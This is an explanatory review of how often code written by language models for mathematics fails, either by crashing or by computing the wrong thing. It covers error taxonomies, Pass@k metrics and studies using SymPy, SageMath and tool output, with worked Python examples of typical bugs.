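# How reliable is code that language models write to check mathematics and science?

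## How reasoning systems use code they write, and how its errors are counted

A large language model produces text one small piece at a time, predicting each piece from what came before. It can make arithmetic mistakes, such as 7 × 8 = 54, even in an otherwise sound solution to a mathematics problem. Developers therefore connect models to machines that run programs. The model writes a short program, usually in Python, the machine runs it, and the output goes back into the text from which the model continues. A system like this, in which the program's output feeds later steps or the final answer, is called a pipeline. Its results depend on the model's code, which sometimes does not run and sometimes runs but computes the wrong thing.

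The method took its present form in November 2022, in two papers with nearly the same idea. Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *PAL* (program-aided language models), noticed that models often split a word problem into the right steps but then make arithmetic mistakes. They had the model write the steps as a program, which a Python interpreter then ran to get the answer. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, identified three weaknesses of working in prose: arithmetic mistakes, equations too hard to solve in running text, and long repetition. To illustrate the third, they calculated that a model that gets each addition right 90% of the time would get a chain of 50 additions right less than 1% of the time.

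Besides doing exact arithmetic, code is useful for search, because a loop can try ten thousand cases in the time a model takes to write out a few in words. Programs can also check reasoning mechanically. Given a set of formal constraints or logical statements, a solver finds solutions or draws conclusions, and a proof assistant, such as Lean, checks every step of a proof written in its own language. The benefit seems to come almost entirely from running the code rather than writing it. In *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026) had six smaller or older models trace their own programs in words. Accuracy was 17%, the same as with ordinary prose reasoning, but it was 49% when Python ran the same programs.

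### One claim, four scripts

Suppose a pipeline has to decide whether n² + n + 41 is prime for every positive integer n. The claim is false, although the formula gives a prime for every n from 1 to 39. It first fails at n = 40, where 40² + 40 + 41 = 1681 = 41².

The model first reads the problem and decides what would answer it, here a value of n for which the formula gives a composite number. It then writes code to search for one. The machine runs the code, and the model uses the output in its answer or in its next step of reasoning. Bai, Min and colleagues (2025) formalize this loop in *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning*. At step t, the model writes code c_t based on the problem q and the record so far, h_t. The interpreter I returns a result r_t = I(c_t), and the code and result are added to the record, h_{t+1} = h_t ∪ c_t ∪ r_t. The loop repeats until the model gives an answer.

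In their own experiments, Gao and colleagues had the model write code only once and took the program's output as the answer. The output is not always the final answer, however. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the program calculates that two trains meet after 2.05 hours, but the answer must be a time of day, so the model still has to convert 2.05 hours after 11 AM into 1:03 PM. Later systems commonly take several turns, writing code, reading the output and writing more, as Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2026) describe in *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter*.

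One script for checking the claim about primes calls `math.isprime`, a plausible name, but Python's `math` module has no such function. Python stops with an error, so the run gives no evidence for or against the claim.

Another script runs without trouble:

```python
from sympy import isprime

for n in range(1, 40):
    if not isprime(n*n + n + 41):
        print("counterexample:", n)
        break
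else:
    print("no counterexample")
```

The script prints "no counterexample" because `range(1, 40)` in Python stops at 39, and the claim fails at 40. With `range(1, 41)`, the script would have refuted the claim. The output doesn't show that 40 was left untested, and the model answers that the claim is true.

A third script searches up to 1,000 and prints "counterexample: 40". But the model has already written a paragraph about how famous this formula is for producing primes, and it answers "true" anyway, so the mistake is in the model's answer rather than the code. In the last case, the script is the same, but the model checks that 1681 is 41 squared and answers that the claim is false.

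The call to `math.isprime` is an execution failure, meaning that the code returns no usable result because of a malformed reply, a syntax error, a crash or a timeout. The loop that stops at 39 is a semantic error, meaning that the code runs or compiles but computes or states something other than what the question required. *Automated Theorem Provers Help Improve Large Language Model Reasoning* (McGinness and Baumgartner, 2024) makes nearly the same distinction for logic programs. Its syntactic errors prevent the tool from parsing its instructions, for example "-?" instead of "?-", or a stray English sentence among the rules. Programs with semantic errors parse but give a wrong output. The paper calls a semantic error shallow if someone can confidently repair it from the program alone, and deep if the repair requires the original problem. The loop that stops at 39 is deep in this sense, since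 `range(1, 40)` doesn't show that the question was about every n.

Execution failures can be divided into parse errors and errors during execution, but the category a mistake falls into depends on the tool. *A Closer Look at Logical Reasoning with LLMs* (2024) makes this division and counts an invented rule as a parse error because the solver's parser rejects it. Python's parser accepts a call to an invented function, and the program crashes only when it reaches the call. The same kind of mistake can therefore be counted in different categories, so counts of "syntax errors" from two tools may not be comparable.

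The loop that stops at 39 could also be classified in two ways. "Semantic error" seems the better label, because the question was about all positive integers and the script tests only some of them. But its output is true of the numbers it tested, and no finite search could establish the claim for every n, so one could instead blame the model for reading too much into the output. Anyone who sorts errors by step has to choose a rule for such cases and state it.

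Using a solver or proof assistant can introduce errors through formalization, which means translating a problem or theorem from ordinary language into a language the tool accepts. A formalization is faithful if it means the same as the original statement. To refute the claim with a solver, the model might ask for whole numbers with n ≥ 1, a > 1, b > 1 and n² + n + 41 = a × b. One solution is n = 40, a = b = 41. If the model omits a > 1, the solver can return n = 1, a = 1, b = 43, which satisfies the remaining constraints but doesn't refute the claim, because 43 is prime. In Lean, a model could state the theorem for n < 40 only, and Lean would accept a correct proof of it even though the statement is not faithful to the original claim.

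### Multiplying the steps

The example suggests a way to split up the chance that a pipeline gives a right answer:

P(right) = P(runs) × P(right given it runs) × P(used rightly given it is right)

The middle factor is the share of running programs that compute what the question called for, and the last is the share of right results that the model then uses correctly. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 95% of programs run, 85% of those are right, and the model uses a right result correctly 97% of the time. Then 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.97 ≈ 0.78, so more than one answer in five is wrong even though each step succeeds at least 85% of the time. Developers can also use these factors to decide what to improve. In this example, making every program run would raise the total only to 0.82, while removing every semantic error would raise it to 0.92.

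Researchers have measured the first two factors since at least 2023. *Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023), which describes a system that translates logic puzzles for solvers, reports both the executable rate, which is the share of generated programs that run and return a result, right or wrong, and the accuracy among the programs that ran. *Prove What You Can* (Canoğlu and Qara, 2026) still separates the two, reporting execution rate, accuracy on what executed, and final accuracy.

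Accuracy among programs that ran slightly overestimates the middle factor, because wrong code can give a right answer. For example, a script for the prime claim might have a broken primality test that rejects 43. It would print "counterexample: 1", the model would answer that the claim is false, and an evaluator who looks only at the verdict would mark it correct. Wrong code reaching the right verdict by luck is not rare when there are only two or three possible verdicts.

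A more important reason the product is only a first approximation is that a failed step need not end the attempt. In a single-pass setting, the model writes its code once, without running or revising it. A harness is the software around a model that lets it run code, see the output and try again. With a harness, the model sees the error message that `math` has no `isprime` and may well import the right function on its next try. Bai and colleagues found that 39.4% of their model's correct responses contained at least one piece of code that had failed to run. The loop that stops at 39 produces no error message, so nothing prompts the model to check it again.

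Allowing for rescue adds two terms to the product:

P(right) = P(runs) × P(right given it runs) × P(used rightly given it is right)
\+ P(fails to run) × P(right answer anyway)
\+ P(runs but is wrong) × P(right answer anyway)

The two "anyway" probabilities are different numbers, one for attempts that began with a crash and one for attempts that began with wrong code. If the model recovers from 60% of crashes and reaches a right answer after 10% of semantic errors, the 0.78 becomes about 0.83. Pan and colleagues built a rescue in by design: when an encoding did not run, their system answered by step-by-step reasoning in prose. For GPT-4 on law-school logic questions, 32.6% of encodings ran and 60.0% of those gave the right answer, while prose reasoning scored 35.1% on the whole set. Then 0.326 × 0.600 + 0.674 × 0.351 ≈ 0.43, and the accuracy they reported was 43.04%. The bare product of the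 first two factors would have been 0.20. (The sum assumes that prose reasoning does as well on the questions whose encodings failed as on the rest, which need not hold in general.)

Some ways of rescuing code that fails to run can hide errors. In *Chain of Code* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024), the model itself supplies the result of any line that Python cannot execute. This is meant for lines such as `is_sarcastic(sentence)`, which are hard to program, and it makes sense there. Applied to the missing `math.isprime`, it would have the model guess whether 1681 is prime, and 1681 looks prime to most people but is 41 × 41. If the model guessed wrong, the program would keep running with a false result and no error message.

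The formula also treats the attempt as a single program. If an answer needs three independent programs, each with the 0.78 chance above, the chance that all go well is about 0.48. Programs within one attempt are rarely independent, since a misreading of the problem tends to spoil all of them.

### Success over several attempts

Models give different answers to the same question on different runs, so researchers repeat each task. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and Pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced Pass^k because an agent that only sometimes handles a request correctly is of little use to a shop or airline.

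If a model succeeds in c of n trials on a task, the standard estimates are

Pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)  and  Pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Researchers then average over tasks. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, work through a task that a model solves in three of five trials. Five trials contain ten different groups of three. Only two trials failed, so every group of three includes a success, and the estimated Pass@3 is 100%. Exactly one group consists of the three successes, and the estimated Pass^3 is 10%. The plain success rate is 60%.

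The formulas for independent attempts can replace counting when the success rate is known, as in the example in Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, where a 75% chance per trial means about a 42% chance of three successes in a row. They are biased when the rate is estimated from a few trials. Using the 60% estimate gives 1 − 0.4³ ≈ 94% for Pass@3 and 0.6³ ≈ 22% for Pass^3. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that this method makes Pass@k consistently too low, and by the same mathematics it makes Pass^k too high. The counting formulas are right on average, but for one task with five trials, neither the 100% from counting nor the 94% is very reliable. The figures become informative only across many tasks.

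Models with the same average success rate can differ in how consistently they solve each task. A model that solves 60% of the tasks every time and never solves the rest has a Pass@3 (the share of tasks solved at least once in three attempts) and a Pass^3 (the share solved in all three) of 60%. A model that has a 60% chance of solving any task on each attempt has a Pass@3 of 94% and a Pass^3 of 22%.

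A high Pass@k is most useful when someone can tell which attempt succeeded. If one of three scripts testing the prime claim prints 40, anyone can confirm the counterexample by multiplying 41 by 41. If the claim were true, three scripts that found no counterexample would not prove it. Hamdi and colleagues point out that Pass@3 does not measure whether the model can identify its correct attempt.

Often a checker does the picking. A checker, often called a "verifier" in papers, is a program or set of tests that accepts or rejects a proposed answer. It can make two kinds of error: a false acceptance, when it passes a wrong answer, and a false rejection, when it fails a right one. Suppose a crude checker for the prime claim accepts any reply that contains the word "false". It falsely accepts "false, because n = 3 fails", although n = 3 gives the prime 53. It falsely rejects "the claim does not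 hold, since n = 40 gives 41²", because that reply doesn't contain the word. The true positive rate is the share of right answers a checker accepts, and the true negative rate is the share of wrong answers it rejects. A checker with a true negative rate of 95% accepts one wrong answer in twenty, but the share of accepted answers that are wrong also depends on how many wrong answers it receives.

### Shares of failures and error rates

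An error figure means little without the model, its date, the task and the denominator, that is, the group of which it is a percentage. The denominator is the part most often lost. In particular, the share of failures that belong to one type is not an error rate. The made-up pipeline above and an equally made-up successor, whose three factors are 0.995, 0.93 and 0.99, make the difference visible:

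| | Older pipeline | Newer pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Execution failures, of all attempts | 5.0% | 0.5% |
| Semantic errors, of all attempts | 14.3% | 7.0% |
| Right output misused, of all attempts | 2.4% | 0.9% |
| All failures, of all attempts | 21.7% | 8.4% |
| Semantic errors, of all failures | 66% | 83% |

Semantic errors have halved, but they make up a larger share of failures because execution failures fell faster. The rising share in the bottom row therefore doesn't mean that models are getting worse at writing the code a question calls for.

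Real figures can be misread in the same way. Hamdi and colleagues examined 249 runs in which a model working in a harness submitted wrong engineering code, and judged that the model's own tests covered too little in 73.1% of these failed runs. The full experiment had 1,020 runs (six models, two harnesses, 17 tasks and five trials of each), so if the 249 include every completed failure, thin testing contributed to a failure in about 18% of all runs. The analysis left out successful runs, and models may have tested many of those just as thinly. The categories also overlap. Models relied on generic consistency checks in 70.3% of the same 249 runs, so the percentages add up to more than 100%.

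Readers need to take even more care with percentages of percentages. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of systems in which several model-driven agents work together. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error was already on record before the failure, much as the "40" was on record for the model that answered "true". In 88% of those runs, or about 63% of all the failed runs, no agent acted on the evidence. Because the sample includes only failures, it can't show how often agents overlook such evidence in general.

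## Python and computer algebra scripts for mathematics problems

Crashes and wrong computations were about equally common among the failures of *MATHSENSEI*, an early system for mathematics (Das, Banerjee and colleagues, 2024). For each problem, gpt-3.5-turbo wrote a Python program, a machine ran it, and the same model wrote an answer from the output. The programs used SymPy, a Python library for computer algebra, which works with exact formulas rather than decimal approximations. On MATH, a set of school competition problems, the code raised accuracy from 34.5% to 44.6%.

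Das and colleagues then sorted 106 MATH problems that the system got wrong, about 15 from each of seven subjects. They also sorted 20 failures from each of two easier sets, GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) and AQuA (multiple-choice algebra). From these two sets, they picked only problems that the model had solved without code.

| What went wrong | MATH (106) | GSM8K (20) | AQuA (20) |
|---|---|---|---|
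| The script did not run | 51 | 1 | 1 |
| The script ran but its reasoning was wrong | 48 | 18 | 6 |
| The output was right and the last step changed it | 7 | 1 | 13 |

(For MATH, the paper's counts by subject add up to 49 and 50 in the first two rows, a discrepancy too small to matter.)

The model failed all 106 MATH problems in the sample, so the 51 crashes among them don't give an overall crash rate. After a crash, the model answered in prose, and the sample excludes cases where that answer was right. If the sample were typical of all failures, about 27% of all MATH problems would involve a crash followed by a wrong answer. The sample is only roughly typical because it gives every subject about the same weight.

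The typical crash messages are familiar to anyone who has written Python in a hurry:

| Message | Mistake in the script |
|---|---|
| `name 'x' is not defined` | It uses a symbol that it never created |
| `'FiniteSet' object has no attribute 'subtract'` | It calls a method that SymPy's sets do not have |
| `name 'divisible_by' is not defined` | It calls a function that does not exist |
| `sympy package not found` | It uses a library without importing it |

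Das and colleagues call these syntactic errors, but most of them are errors during execution.

The type of failure depends heavily on the subject. In intermediate algebra, 14 of 15 failures were crashes, mostly because the model could not express the mathematical objects in code. In geometry, 12 of 15 failures were scripts that ran but were based on wrong reasoning. Many MATH geometry problems include a figure written as drawing instructions, which the model often misinterpreted, so its script did calculations for the wrong figure.

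On GSM8K, the problem was the code itself. In the 18 failures with wrong reasoning, the model had used SymPy objects for simple arithmetic, and dropping SymPy raised accuracy by 2–3%. On AQuA, the model lost 13 of 20 right outputs in the last step. It may have gone wrong in matching its number to one of the five multiple-choice options. Das and colleagues give an example of a right output being lost, from a MATH problem they tried with the WolframAlpha engine instead of Python. The problem asked for a + d + e when −2x² − 20x − 53 is written as a(x + d)² + e. The engine correctly returned −2(x + 5)² − 3, but the model read d as −5 and answered −10 instead of 0.

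### Library calls, loops and bare answers

A year later, crashes were already rare in at least one commercial model. Al-Khalili, Howell and Klakow (2025), in *Evaluating Grounded Reasoning by Code-Assisted LLMs for Mathematics*, counted programs with bugs on MATH500, a 500-problem sample of MATH. StarCoder2, an open model with 15 billion parameters, wrote 60 of them, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion wrote 40, and GPT-4o-mini wrote 5. That is 12%, 8% and 1% of the problems. The bugs were of the same kinds as in 2024. StarCoder2 called a function `log3` that Python's `math` module does not have, and Qwen2.5 asked a decimal number for its denominator. The share of untouched programs that would have failed is probably higher, because Al-Khalili and colleagues discarded programs that Python could not parse and automatically repaired missing imports and some wrong indentation. (These figures are from the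 preprint. A workshop published the paper in July 2025 as *Evaluating Intermediate Reasoning of Code-Assisted Large Language Models for Mathematics*.)

Al-Khalili and colleagues were mainly interested in how a program reaches its answer. To find the least common multiple of 4 and 6, a program can call the library function `math.lcm(4, 6)`, carry out Euclid's algorithm from scratch, or use brute force, trying 1, 2, 3 and so on until it finds a number that both 4 and 6 divide. It can also just `return 12`, which the researchers call "no logic" because the model worked out the answer without the code. Very easy problems need only basic operations such as addition. The researchers labelled 300 programs by hand and trained a small classifier to sort the rest. The classifier agreed with the human labels 81% of the time.

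Harder problems changed the mix. On ASDiv, a set of grade-school word problems, brute force and bare answers were uncommon for the newer models. Only 14% of GPT-4o-mini's programs and 7% of Qwen2.5's were brute force, bare answers or disorganized code. Going from ASDiv to MATH500, the number of library-call programs fell by about half, while brute force and bare answers doubled. Brute force did not clearly do worse, however:

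| Share of programs with the right answer | GPT-4o-mini, ASDiv | GPT-4o-mini, MATH500 | Qwen2.5, MATH500 | StarCoder2, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library call | 90.5% | 56.5% | 48.6% | 10.0% |
| Basic operations | 96.5% | 59.2% | 54.2% | 17.1% |
| Written from scratch | 86.3% | 48.7% | 54.5% | 0.0% |
| Brute force | 77.7% | 48.6% | 60.2% | 25.0% |
| No logic | 85.7% | 56.8% | 62.5% | 46.1% |

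(The table leaves out disorganized programs, a type that the classifier often got wrong.)

The programs in each row answer different problems, so the last two columns don't show that models should stop calling libraries. A model probably returns a bare answer when it can find the answer without running code, and writes a loop when there are few cases to try. It seems clear that difficulty mattered more than the type of program, since GPT-4o-mini lost roughly 30 to 40 points in every row.

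The table also shows that crashes had become a minor cause of that model's failures. The model got at least a third of its MATH500 problems wrong, and programs with bugs caused at most 5 of those failures, about 3%.

Al-Khalili and colleagues also manually examined why Llama 3.1 and StarCoder2 did so badly on ASDiv. Of 20 library-call programs, 18 used the wrong mathematical concept and the other two copied information incorrectly from the question. Llama's programs written from scratch sometimes computed the greatest common divisor when the question asked for the least common multiple, or the reverse. Of 20 programs with basic operations, 8 included a number that the model had calculated itself instead of leaving the calculation to Python. This defeats the purpose of using code, because Python can't correct a wrong number that the model supplies.

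### Output rules and programming contests

Some scripts break a rule of the test harness and fail even though their mathematics may be right. In *Representation Robustness under Executable Reasoning Constraints in Large Language Models*, Nath, Graf and colleagues (2026) gave 85 school algebra problems to GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 3.3 70B. Each problem came as a story, as an equation, and as an equation described in words. The models had to reply with only Python between fixed markers and store the answer in a given variable. The harness banned imports and supplied exact fractions and square roots. Nath and colleagues sorted the failures into broken output rules, crashes or timeouts, and wrong results.

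The five models failed in different ways. Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly failed by breaking the output rules, while other models more often wrote code that crashed or computed a wrong result. Some models' code was accurate whenever it ran, but they did not reliably produce code that ran. A harness with looser rules would accept some of the replies this one rejected, such as a script that begins with `import math`, so these failures depend on the harness as much as on the model.

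Code made little difference to accuracy on these problems. The difference between direct answers and code was statistically significant for problems written as stories or equations, but not for equations written in words, and it was small in all three cases (Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1, was between 0.03 and 0.07). Nath and colleagues left out problems with π, logarithms or cube roots so that every answer would be exact. This made answers easier to grade, but it also removed many of the chances for a script to go wrong unnoticed.

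Programming contests offer much larger samples, although their tasks ask for a general algorithm rather than one answer. In *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* (2026), 183 of GPT-4o's 199 failures (92%) were programs that ran and gave a wrong answer. A Claude model had 115 failures, of which 80 were of this kind and 31 did not compile, apparently because long reasoning before the code broke the format of the reply. In *CodeEval* (2026), which covers 602 general Python tasks, syntax errors averaged 1.8% across models, while crashes and logic errors together averaged 12.4%.

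Crashes remain common on hard algorithmic tasks, however. *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (2026) compares problems that have efficient algorithms with NP-complete problems, which have no known efficient algorithm. Programs failed 37.6% of test cases on the easier problems, and 46.6% of these failures were wrong answers and 23.2% were crashes. On the NP-complete problems they failed 60.9% of test cases, and 33.2% of these failures were wrong answers and 44.1% were crashes. Crashes therefore rose from about 9% to 27% of all test cases. These are percentages of test cases rather than programs, so a program that crashes on every input counts many times. The models also range from Gemma 3 4B, which is very weak, to Gemini 3.8 Flash, which rarely ran out of time and failed through both wrong answers and crashes.

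Larger models may also invent functions such as `log3`. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, asked 17 open-weight models for programs that were impossible to write as requested, for instance because the request named a nonexistent package. When the request named something plausible but fictional, models with at most 7 billion parameters wrote code as if it existed 88% of the time, and models with at least 80 billion did so 61% of the time. The requests supplied the false names, so the figures are weak evidence of how often a model invents a function unprompted while solving an equation.

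### Computer algebra on research problems

By mid-2026 researchers were testing models on much harder mathematics. *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* (Snopov and Magai, 2026) used 133 problems from recent research papers, each with a number or formula as its answer. Fifteen models tried every problem twice, once with no tools and once with up to 15 tool calls. Each call could run code in SageMath or consult its documentation. SageMath is an open-source system that combines many computer algebra programs behind a Python-like language. Each piece of code could run for at most 45 seconds and could not use anything stored in memory by earlier code.

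Every model solved more problems with the tools, with an average gain of 9.7 percentage points. Kimi K2.7 improved the least, solving two more problems, and Qwen 3.7 Max improved the most, from 42.1% to 69.9%.

| Model | Solved without tools | Solved with tools | SageMath calls that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 67.7% | 75.2% | 85% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66.2% | 73.7% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 61.7% | 72.9% | 84% |
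| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 52.6% | 63.2% | 81% |
| Kimi K2.7 | 57.1% | 58.6% | under 50% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 33.1% | 48.9% | 62% |
| Grok 4.3 | 39.1% | 42.9% | 42% |

Combinatorics gained the most, rising from 41% to 60% averaged over the models. In one problem that shows why, GPT-5.5 had to find a formula for the number of permutations of length 2n with certain properties. It listed the permutations for small n, counted 1, 2, 6, 14, 35 and 89 of them, and wrote a faster program to extend the sequence. It then looked for a matching combination of Motzkin numbers (a standard counting sequence, 1, 1, 2, 4, 9, 21, ...). It found M(n+1) − 2M(n−1) + M(n−3), which gives 6, 14, 35 and 89 for n = 3 to 6 and is the formula in the source paper. Matching the computed cases does not prove the formula, but the test did not require a proof.

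SageMath covers group theory well, and the average score there rose by 10.4 points with the tools, but the gain came from weaker models catching up. No model got above 44%, and GPT-5.5 did worse with the tools than without them. The models made 9.1 SageMath calls per group theory problem, compared with 4.4 in probability, where they solved 86%. Many group theory problems are probably hard because the solver has to know which theorem applies, and computing more examples doesn't show that. Number theory gained only 4.5 points, but from a much higher starting score of 70%.

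Snopov and Magai recorded 2,547 calls that ended in a Python exception (an error that stops the script). Claude Opus 4.7 had 31 in 435 calls (7%), and DeepSeek V3.2 had 459 in 1,549 (30%). Syntax errors were rare except in Grok 4.3, which produced 248 of the 336 by writing whole programs on one line. The most common exception was a `TypeError` (786 cases), where a script gives SageMath the wrong kind of object. Another 664 were undefined names, typically because the model used a variable from the previous call even though each call starts with an empty memory. In 2024, gpt-3.5-turbo produced the same error message by never defining a symbol.

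For the strongest models, exceptions were no longer the main cause of failed calls. About 7% of Opus 4.7's calls raised an exception, but 16% failed; the other failures were timeouts or crashes of SageMath itself. Opus 4.8 timed out on 22.6% of its calls and Claude Sonnet 5 on 41%. Sonnet tended to try an enumeration that was far too large and, when it timed out, a variant of the same enumeration. After a failed call, its next call succeeded only 16% of the time, compared with 77% for GPT-5.5. Even so, Sonnet solved 66.9% of the problems, and Opus 4.8 came second overall.

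These figures probably overstate how much computer algebra would help in mathematics generally, because Snopov and Magai selected problems that SageMath could help with. The tools also came with a harness that allowed repeated attempts, which may account for part of the gain. The last column of the table gives executable rates, so it doesn't show how many calls returned a correct answer to the wrong question.

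### Scripts that run and give the wrong answer

Published counts usually put all such scripts in one category, as Das and colleagues did with their 48 MATH problems. But the mistakes behind them differ a good deal, and some are much easier to notice than others.

The simplest is to misread a quantity in the question. One of the MATH problems asks how many ways there are to arrange the letters of the word NINE, and gpt-3.5-turbo's script amounted to this:

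```python
from math import factorial
print(factorial(len("NINE")))   # 24
```

The word has two N's, so 4! = 24 counts each arrangement twice and the answer is 12. Python computed 4! correctly, but it was the wrong formula. A model can make the same kind of mistake with a sign. When asked for 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + ... + 2007, the model had WolframAlpha add up (−1)ⁿ·n, which starts with −1 instead of 1, and got −1004 instead of 1004.

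Errors sometimes come partly from the question. In one word problem that Nath and colleagues used, George takes a bus out of town at 20 miles per hour, walks back at 3 miles per hour, and is away for six hours. The question is how far he went.

```python
from fractions import Fraction
x = 6 / (Fraction(1, 20) + Fraction(1, 3))
print(x, 2 * x)   # 360/23 720/23
```

The answer to the equation version of the problem is x, the distance one way. If a model interprets "how far did he go" as the whole trip, its code will look correct but return twice that distance.

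A search range can be too small, like the loop that stopped at 39, and the shortfall can be enormous. Suppose the question is whether x² − 61y² = 1 has a solution in positive whole numbers:

```python
from math import isqrt

hits = []
for y in range(1, 10**6):
    s = 61 * y * y + 1
    if isqrt(s) ** 2 == s:
        hits.append(y)
print(hits)   # []
```

A search over a million values of y misses the smallest solution, which has y = 226,153,980. Widening the range doesn't help much, because a plain Python loop that long would probably hit a 45-second limit. A method based on continued fractions finds the solution in about twenty steps. Knowing the right library function helps most on problems like this, where brute force is weakest.

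Floating-point numbers, the rounded decimals that computers normally use for fractions, cause trouble when a script tests whether two of them are equal or whether one is whole. This script counts the perfect cubes up to 1,000:

```python
cubes = [n for n in range(1, 1001) if (n ** (1/3)).is_integer()]
print(len(cubes))   # 3
```

A Python script that looks for perfect cubes by checking whether n ** (1/3) is a whole number misses most of the first ten. Python stores 1/3 as a number slightly below one third, so the cube root of 64 comes out as 3.9999999999999996. Only the roots of 1, 8 and 27 happen to round to the right value. A safe test rounds the root to the nearest whole number, cubes it, and compares the result with n, so the comparison uses only whole numbers.

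Doing everything with a symbolic engine, as Bagheri Nezhad, Li and Agrawal (2026) do in *SymCode*, can avoid rounding errors of this kind, but symbols bring mistakes of their own. SymPy needs to know what kind of number a symbol stands for, and the script has to tell it:

```python
from sympy import symbols, solve

x = symbols('x', positive=True)
print(sum(solve(x**2 - 2*x - 3, x)))   # 3

y = symbols('y')
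print(len(solve(y**3 - 1, y)))         # 3
```

If the first question asked for the sum of all solutions, the answer should be 2, because the solutions are 3 and −1. Declaring x positive made SymPy drop the −1. The second script declares nothing about y, so SymPy includes complex solutions and returns three. If the question was about real solutions, there is only one, y = 1. Printing the solutions instead of their number would have exposed the mistake. In one of the SageMath problems, the output did show GPT-5.5 that something was wrong, because its first numerical attempt returned complex values for a quantity that had to be real. It then rewrote the calculation and got the right constant.

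Roots can also appear or vanish while the model prepares an equation for the computer. To solve √(x + 3) = x − 3, a model might square both sides first:

```python
from sympy import symbols, solve, sin

x = symbols('x')
print(solve(x + 3 - (x - 3)**2, x))   # [1, 6]
print(solve(sin(x), x))               # [0, pi]
```

Only 6 solves the original equation. At x = 1, the left side is 2 and the right side is −2, and squaring makes them equal. The last line loses roots instead. If the question asks how many solutions sin x = 0 has from 0 to 4π, the answer is five, but SymPy's `solve` returns only 0 and π, the solutions within one period. A script can catch a false root by substituting it into the original equation. That check doesn't reveal missing roots, because 0 and π both pass it.

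## How models use the output of their own code

After a script runs, the model must then turn the output into an answer. MATHSENSEI sometimes failed to carry a correct output into its answer, but a model can also reach the right answer after its code crashes. Bai and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write code as it reasons, then ran it 16 times on each of 60 problems from the AIME, a competition for strong American high school students. They counted how often failing and working code appeared in right and wrong answers.

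| | Right answers (345) | Wrong answers (615) |
|---|---|---|
| All the code ran | 60.6% | 36.0% |
| At least one piece of code failed | 39.4% | 64.0% |
| The last piece of code ran | 65.5% | 40.2% |
| Pieces of code per answer | 1.47 | 2.11 |

Bai and colleagues suggest that an error message helps because it gives the model new information and makes it revise its work. A plausible number can instead lead the model to stop searching too early. They blame flawed code for the 36.0% of wrong answers in which all the code ran, although these counts don't show whether the code was flawed or the model misused correct output.

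The explanation is plausible, but the table supports it only weakly. Responses in which some code failed were still right less often (26% of about 530) than those in which all the code ran (49% of about 430). The model also doesn't seem to have repaired much code. About 136 of the right responses included code that failed, and in all but about 17 of them the last piece of code failed too. When the last piece failed, the model must have taken the answer from earlier output or worked it out in prose.

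Repeated code failures seem to make a model's answers worse. In *PruneTIR*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3-8B averaged 2.0 failed code calls in its right answers on AIME 2024 and 14.6 in its wrong ones. In at least half of the wrong answers, every call failed. When the model fixed an error at all, it usually did so within a few turns. Zhang and colleagues then changed the harness to delete failed calls from the record once the model had fixed them, restart the model from before the error if it was still stuck after two more turns, and tell it to continue without code if restarting didn't help. Accuracy rose from 62.1% to 72.7%. The counts alone are weaker evidence of harm than this gain, because hard problems cause both more failed calls and more wrong answers. But the gain doesn't show how much of the benefit came from deleting old errors and how much from restarting.

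Both models are weak by current standards. The model that Bai and colleagues trained solved 29.2% of the AIME 2025 problems, while *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) reports 99.2% for two open models with a Python interpreter.

### Adopting wrong output and ignoring right output

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested how often models accept wrong numbers from code they run. They gave 14 models 300 short calculations, such as divisions and logarithms, and a way to run code. Whenever a script ran, the researchers multiplied or divided every number in its output by a factor between 1.01 and 2. For half of the problems, they also reversed the sign.

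On average, the models gave the altered number as their answer 35.5% of the time. The rate was 33.5% even on problems that the same model could solve without running code. Rates ranged from 4.9% for Muse Glimmer 30B to 60.4% for GPT-5.4-nano, with Gemini 3.7 Flash at 8.3%. When the altered numbers were off by a factor of 2 to 101, the average was still 24.5%.

Many of the models had detected the problem. Two Qwen models, whose full reasoning Yang and colleagues could read, mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of the runs in which they adopted the altered number. In 73% and 64% of those runs, they had written down the correct value. Six models adopted 40.2% of the altered numbers when these came from their own code, but only 1.8% when the user supplied the same output in the question. Instructing the models to check conflicting results with further tool calls lowered the 40.2% to 30.4%, without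 reducing accuracy when the output was correct.

It is unclear how far this finding applies to semantic errors. Python does not normally return wrong sums, so trusting its output was reasonable. The code in the experiment was also correct, so rereading it would not have revealed the error. A model could find a semantic error by rereading its code, but the misunderstanding that caused the error may also make the output look right.

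Following a tool's output can also be the right behavior. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested models with made-up lookup tools whose results contradicted what the models had probably memorized, and counted an answer as correct if it followed the tool. Llama 3.1 8B ignored the result in 30.4% of these tasks and Grok 4.3 in 1.7%. The behavior that Yang and colleagues count as a failure is therefore a success here, and a model can't distinguish the two situations using only the number the tool returns.

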